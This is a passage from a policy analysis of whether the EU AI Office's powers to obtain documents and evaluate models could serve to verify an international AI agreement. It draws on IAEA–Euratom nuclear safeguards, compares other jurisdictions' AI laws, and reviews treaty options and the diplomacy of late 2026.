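The two organisations duplicated much of each other's work. Thorstensen and Chitumbo's 1995 article *Safeguards in the European Union* reports that the IAEA spent 650 and 400 inspection days a year at two plants making mixed plutonium and uranium fuel, and 450 at a uranium fuel plant. In 1990 the two organisations together probably took more than 600 samples, when about half that number would have been enough. They were also developing separate video surveillance systems.

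In 1992 the IAEA and Euratom agreed on a "New Partnership Approach". Where possible, one inspector did each job, with quality controls that let both organisations rely on the result. They shared laboratories and replaced some visits with cameras and seals. At one German plant, the IAEA's effort fell from 450 inspection days a year to 65. Across the countries concerned, it fell from about 3,000 to about 1,200, partly because two large plants closed.

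The IAEA stopped duplicating work but kept its independence. Its Director General, Hans Blix, told the Board in 1992 that the agency would accept a genuine partnership but would not delegate its tasks. It needed access to all necessary information and the ability to reach its own conclusions. Thorstensen and Chitumbo were IAEA officials, and Euratom may have seen the dispute differently.

In an AI agreement modelled on this system, the AI Office would collect declarations and run evaluations. An international body would attend some of the evaluations, repeat a sample of the tests and decide whether the EU's companies had complied.

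#### Where the analogy fails

Nuclear inspectors can weigh material, compare it with the accounts, and repeat the check next month. Computing power leaves no such stock to measure. After a training run ends, the chips are free for other work, and only records and the model itself remain. A company can also copy a model, unlike plutonium.

Euratom's inspectors enter nuclear plants, but the AI Office cannot enter an AI developer's premises to investigate a model. Even if it could, it would find relatively little to inspect in Europe, because it supervises many companies whose data centres and engineers are in the United States or China. The states in the nuclear agreement, by contrast, accepted checks on activities in their own territory.

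The 1973 safeguards agreement between Euratom and the IAEA covered only countries that had given up nuclear weapons, but an AI agreement would be much less useful if it left out the countries with the most powerful models. A state that moves nuclear material to a permitted military use must tell the IAEA and keep it informed of the total quantity. The AI Act, by contrast, excludes AI systems used only for defence or national security, and companies do not have to tell the AI Office how much computing power they use for them.

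The nuclear system also failed to detect undeclared activity, the task for which the AI Office is worst equipped. The IAEA acknowledges that its checks focused mainly on what states declared until the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, which Iraq had pursued despite a comprehensive safeguards agreement. In 1997 the agency's Board approved a model protocol giving inspectors more legal authority to look for undeclared activities. AI Office officials mostly read documents, so they are even more likely to miss a hidden programme than inspectors who could visit plants.

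### Whether other states would believe the findings

A government that limits its own AI industry takes a risk if its rival cheats. If it relied on the AI Office to verify compliance, it would be trusting officials who answer to someone else. The Commission, which supervises models through the AI Office, also promotes European AI companies and negotiates trade deals, so Washington or Beijing might suspect it of going easy on Mistral. Neither could check by reading the evidence, since much of it would be confidential. In nuclear verification, the IAEA would not delegate its tasks to Euratom, even though Euratom had more than 30 years of experience.

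This distrust affects some findings more than others. If the AI Office reported that Mistral had broken the rules, China would have little reason to doubt it, because the Commission gains nothing by accusing a European company. A report that cleared Mistral would convince far fewer people. The American government might doubt a finding that OpenAI had broken the rules and more readily accept one that cleared it, since it already accuses the EU of targeting American companies.

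Joint or observed evaluations would let other states see the evidence for themselves. One could work like this:

1. The AI Office and the observers agree on which risks to test and choose tasks at random from a larger set.
2. Engineers calculate a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them.
3. The Office's evaluators run the tests while the observers watch, and the observers run some tests themselves.
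4. Both sides compare the fingerprint with that of the model that customers use.
5. Each side writes its own conclusions.

This would remove most of the need to trust the AI Office about the test results. Comparing the fingerprints is the hardest step, because the company controls the servers that customers use and could report a false fingerprint. Special chip features make it possible to run an agreed test on a confidential model and confirm which model was tested, without showing either side the other's secrets. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this approach with Anthropic. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined government, so for now the observers would have to rely partly on inspecting the servers.

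For its January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations, the European Commission has asked experts whether outside evaluators working within a company should have access to its internal-only models, training data and incident records. An evaluator with that much access might come across Model B, although the company could still keep it on a separate system.

Observers from several countries would also need to agree on who was qualified. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a report on an earlier workshop, covers evaluators' skills and independence and could be a starting point. Experts whom the Commission appoints must keep what they learn secret, so the observers could report to their own governments only if a treaty allowed it or the provider consented.

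Observed evaluations would be easiest to arrange between friendly countries. A Chinese official watching a test of an American model in San Francisco might need a US export licence, because the US government's June 2026 order on Anthropic's models covered foreigners inside the United States. The Commission would also object, because foreign observers could pass its private test questions to companies in their own countries. The parties could write separate tests for the agreement, but this would duplicate some of the work that the Commission's contractors are already doing.

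## Could other countries or a treaty copy the EU's powers?

Governments that doubt the AI Office's findings could seek similar powers. People who call the EU regime a template may mean that other countries could pass similar laws, that regulators could accept each other's findings, or that a treaty could require its parties to hold such powers. Each of these could happen without the others. For example, Brazil could copy Article 92 and still distrust the Commission's evaluations, while Britain could rely on them without passing any law.

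### Similar laws elsewhere

The usual argument that other countries will follow the EU starts with the size of its market. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) distinguishes two ways EU rules spread. In a de facto Brussels effect, companies also sell the EU-compliant version elsewhere because one version costs less than two. In a de jure effect, other governments adopt similar rules.

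According to Siegmann and Anderljung, a de facto effect is more likely if:

- the market is large and multinational companies serve it
- its rules are stricter than those elsewhere
- its regulator is capable
- customers will keep buying the product even if compliance makes it dearer or worse
- separate versions are expensive to maintain

They expected both effects for parts of the AI Act. But they wrote before legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models, and they said only that a de facto effect was possible for such models.

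The last condition is the most doubtful for AI models. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, set out the objection by comparing the AI Act with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Companies that rebuilt their data systems to meet the GDPR had no reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. But an AI company can sell the same model everywhere while giving European customers full documentation and others the minimum. The paper also cites a counterargument by Iradukunda (2025), who argues that the Code of Practice's safety measures apply to the model itself, so signatories would follow the Code worldwide because adapting a model for each market would be expensive.

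How much the EU's rules help people elsewhere depends on the duty. A company cannot limit protection against theft of its model's weights to Europeans, so better security helps everyone. But it could apply stricter filters to European users alone, because filters can run separately from the model. The model report goes to the AI Office and not to other governments. The EU's rules could therefore make a model safer in Brazil without giving Brazilian officials any new information about it.

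Other governments would have to pass laws to get similar powers. Siegmann and Anderljung expect some to do so because they admire the EU's rules, because the EU promotes them in international negotiations, or because trade deals encourage it. Governments also have more reason to copy rules that companies already follow. Once a developer has written a model report for the AI Office, giving it to a second government costs little extra. Opening the model to a second team of evaluators costs more and exposes more secrets.

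Anton Leicht, whose criticism Schwab and colleagues discuss, doubts that the EU's approach will spread. He argues that EU technology rules influenced other countries when the subject attracted little political attention, but that AI now attracts much more. The US government now treats control over its AI industry as a strategic matter. Leicht thinks countries without leading developers should concentrate on how people use AI within their borders.

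Smaller countries would also find the powers harder to use, because large fines are most likely to drive out companies that earn little there. If Chile copied the EU's maximum fine, a developer that earned 0.3% of its worldwide turnover in Chile could face a fine worth ten years of its Chilean sales. Several countries could reduce this problem by jointly enforcing a shared law, as the EU's members do.

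### What other laws allow

Few countries have copied the EU's powers. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. Almost every evaluation body they found lacked the power to act on its results.

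The table compares the EU's powers with those under five laws elsewhere. "No express power" means the law does not mention the power, though officials may have general powers under other laws.

| Law | Demand documents | Test a model | See its weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Articles 91 and 92 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if appropriate to the evaluation |
| California, SB 53 | Companies must send certain reports. The Attorney General can subpoena more under general state law | No express power | No express power |
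| New York, RAISE Act | Companies must report safety incidents | No express power | No express power |
| Illinois, video interview law | Some employers must report figures on applicants' race and ethnicity | No | No |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Yes, and officials may enter offices | No express power | No express power |
| China, generative AI measures | Yes | Yes, in practice before public release | No express power, but providers must give technical support |

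*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection as the main elements of California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The strictest duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

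Developers must also send the California office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. California can therefore receive information about models that the AI Office may have no authority over. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is very small for a company with billions in revenue.

New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to supervise them. The Illinois law concerns employers that use AI to assess video interviews, so it does not help the state examine a developer's model.

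Federal policy makes these state laws less secure. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and attached conditions to some federal funding. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the order as in force but contested. If a court struck down SB 53, companies would no longer have to send California the summaries about internal models.

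South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, looks more like the EU's law. It imposes safety duties above a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP and requires some foreign companies to appoint a domestic representative. The science ministry can demand material and, unlike the AI Office when it investigates a model, can send officials into a company's offices. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000, and the government promised companies at least a year without fines.

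China comes closest to the EU's testing power. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, authorities can inspect a service, and its provider must explain its training data and algorithms on request. Officials also test chatbots before approving them for the public, largely to check their answers to politically sensitive questions. The Measures exempt research and development of AI that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they leave a gap for internal models much like the one in the EU's rules.

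Siegmann and Anderljung thought China was more likely than the United States to adopt EU-like rules, partly because it had copied EU laws before. The Chinese Measures are weak evidence for this prediction, because they took effect a year before the AI Act entered into force.

### Accepting each other's findings

Regulators could avoid repeating each other's work if they accepted each other's findings. They would need to know that a result meant the same thing in both countries, so common thresholds and documents matter. Christoph points to the international network of AI safety institutes, whose members are developing shared approaches to evaluation and documentation. He argues that regulators elsewhere can build on the EU's work if it produces "portable compliance information" rather than mere paperwork.

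The EU, California and South Korea already set different compute thresholds. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU but is below the threshold in California and South Korea. Every model above their threshold is also above the EU's, so documents written for the EU could cover any such model sold there, while documents written for California would leave out models that exceed only the EU's threshold.

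The laws also define danger differently. Gomez and colleagues (2026), cited by Schwab and colleagues, found no direct EU counterpart to California's "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents". California's definition of catastrophic risk covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A report limited to such incidents might omit harmful manipulation, which the EU's Code of Practice covers. The AI Office could still use the report's results on biological weapons, for instance, and ask the company for the rest.

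Some laws already include recognition provisions, but none would let the AI Office and a foreign regulator rely on each other's findings about a model. California's emergency services office may accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, but not a foreign one. Article 39 of the AI Act allows certification bodies from countries that have an agreement with the EU to assess high-risk AI systems. Chapter V has no similar provision for general-purpose models.

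Medicines are a more useful precedent. Since July 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its counterparts in all EU member states have been able to rely on each other's inspections of factories that make medicines for people. The FDA first assessed the authorities in each member state, and a separate commitment allowed it to share trade secrets from inspections with EU regulators. The process took years, even though both sides had the legal power to inspect and long experience of doing so.

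Most of the AI Office's potential partners cannot require AI developers to provide documents or model access. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart depend on the developers' cooperation, but their results could still be useful. If Britain's institute found that a model could attack a power grid, the AI Office could treat the finding as a reason to investigate, provided the institute was free to share it. A finding that the model was safe would deserve less trust unless the institute had also tested it without filters.

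Accreditation could help regulators judge who is competent to run the tests. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes two international networks, IAF and ILAC, that support mutual recognition of accredited certification and testing, and argues that they must be extended to AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that grades countries, counts membership of these networks as one indicator of a country's capacity to cooperate on AI. But membership doesn't show that a country has anyone able to test a frontier model for sabotage, because the networks cover laboratories that test ordinary products such as building materials.

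Recognition also means that other countries inherit any mistakes. If the AI Office missed a dangerous ability and ten governments relied on its report, all ten would miss it too. Regulators could share methods and avoid duplicating routine tests, but still repeat a sample of the most important tests.

### A treaty that requires the powers

A treaty binds governments, but private companies build most advanced AI models, so governments need national laws to make companies follow the treaty's terms. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would check each state's rules and oversight against international standards and certify the states that met them. Each state would still regulate its own companies.

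Other states would put pressure on uncertified countries by banning imports of goods whose supply chains had used AI from those countries. According to *International Governance of Civilian AI*, they could also agree to stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to uncertified countries. The proposal borrows from the bodies that set standards for civil aviation, shipping and money laundering. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that these bodies monitor whether governments adopt the right rules and, in some cases, whether they enforce them.

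Treaties have required governments to create investigative powers before. Article 18 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime (2001) obliges each party to let its authorities order people and companies to hand over computer data. The United States ratified the convention in 2006 without passing a new law, because its authorities already had the powers. It has no federal equivalent of Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act, so a similar AI treaty would require Congress to create new powers over one of the country's most important industries.

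Governments can also weaken such powers when they write them into national law. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets international inspectors visit private chemical plants and requires its parties to pass laws that bind their citizens and companies. The American law that implements it lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. A similar exception to an AI treaty could cover the most capable models, because governments increasingly regard them as security assets.

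A treaty could not simply copy the EU's text either, because the EU's powers mostly depend on a company placing its model on the market. That suits a region that buys most of its advanced AI from abroad, but a treaty would need to give powers to the state where the company develops the model, whether or not anyone sells it. The same clauses would then be more useful in the United States than in Europe, because American officials could reach the developers' staff, offices and many of their data centres.

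Certification also has to check whether countries enforce their laws. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, reviews enforcement as well as legislation. In 2016 it rated the United States non-compliant on identifying the real owners of companies. In 2021 Congress enacted a law requiring companies to report their owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies. Outside pressure may have helped to change a powerful state's law, but it did not prevent the exemption.

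The import ban would probably be the weakest part of the scheme. If the United States refused certification, other countries would have to ban American products that relied on American AI, or goods that their own exporters had designed with it. Few governments would accept the cost. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* mentions the opposite approach, in which future rules would limit access to powerful AI in countries with inadequate governance. Countries that want the technology would then have a reason to regulate it. This could work if the United States and China supported the treaty, but other countries couldn't use it to make those two join.

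### The diplomacy of late 2026

In autumn 2026, European leaders argued that the AI Act qualifies the EU to lead international work on AI. In her State of the Union speech on 16 September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen backed calls from the heads of AI companies to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the development of the most advanced models. She said she would invite the leading laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their efforts, according to Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026). In October, AFP still described the talks as a proposal.

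Von der Leyen was asking for a conversation with companies that the AI Office was already questioning. She did not say that the Commission would use its powers to slow anyone down. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*, also note that her view of European AI has changed. In 2025 she called it essential to Europe's independence, but she now says that Europe need not build the leading technology to benefit from it most.

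The speech also contained a more practical plan. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) reports that the EU will work with Canada, Britain and other partners on evaluating and verifying models, early warning and AI security. Von der Leyen also proposed expanding the EU's trade agreement with Canada into an alliance that covers AI. Siegmann and Anderljung expected EU rules to spread through trade links of this kind, though von der Leyen did not suggest that Canada should adopt Article 92.

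At the UN General Assembly a week later, European Council President António Costa called for global AI rules and said the UN should have a "central role" in setting standards, according to The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (2026).

The White House chose a voluntary accord rather than legal powers like the EU's. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September, promising internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, so an auditor appointed under it could not compel a company to provide anything. If the companies produce audit reports, the AI Office could request them under Article 91 when necessary to check compliance with the AI Act.

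The United States and China can hold the dialogue they agreed to in September without the EU. The EU could become useful if the dialogue led to commitments about models sold in Europe, because the Commission regulates both American and Chinese companies there.

Dublin hosted two AI summits that autumn. At the first, on 14 October, the Irish government presented a declaration on investment in European AI, according to UA.News' *Dublin Declaration on sovereign AI in the EU presented*. At the second, on 13 November, EU leaders held their first meeting devoted to AI. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an agenda that put competitiveness first. The leaders heard from Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who has long warned about the dangers of AI.

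After the November meeting, Costa said that experience with the AI Act enabled the EU to help shape international standards in the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). Funding was discussed more concretely, and Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that von der Leyen spoke of about €30 billion for seven large computing centres and at least €500 billion for Europe's wider technological independence. The leaders will return to AI on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

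These priorities could weaken the EU's case abroad, because the spending gives other governments more reason to suspect the Commission of favouring Mistral. But having European developers could strengthen the EU's negotiating position, because it would be offering to restrict its own companies as well as foreign ones.

### Proposals to build verification on the EU regime

No official or scholarly proposal appears to name the EU regime as the basis for verifying an international agreement. Von der Leyen's speech comes closest among official statements, but she did not propose that the AI Office check compliance with a treaty as part of the promised work on verification. Costa spoke of standards, not inspections. The Finnish and Norwegian initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety would create a new institution.

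Among researchers' proposals, Christoph's idea of portable compliance information comes closest, but it concerns regulators who build on EU documents, not a treaty. Trager and colleagues published their plan in 2023, before the AI Act became law, and designed a new organisation rather than an expanded AI Office. Schwab and colleagues think that countries without leading developers can build the "operational machinery" around international agreements, even if they cannot write the treaties that bind the laboratories. The EU already has some of that machinery, but nobody has yet published a detailed plan for using it to support such agreements.
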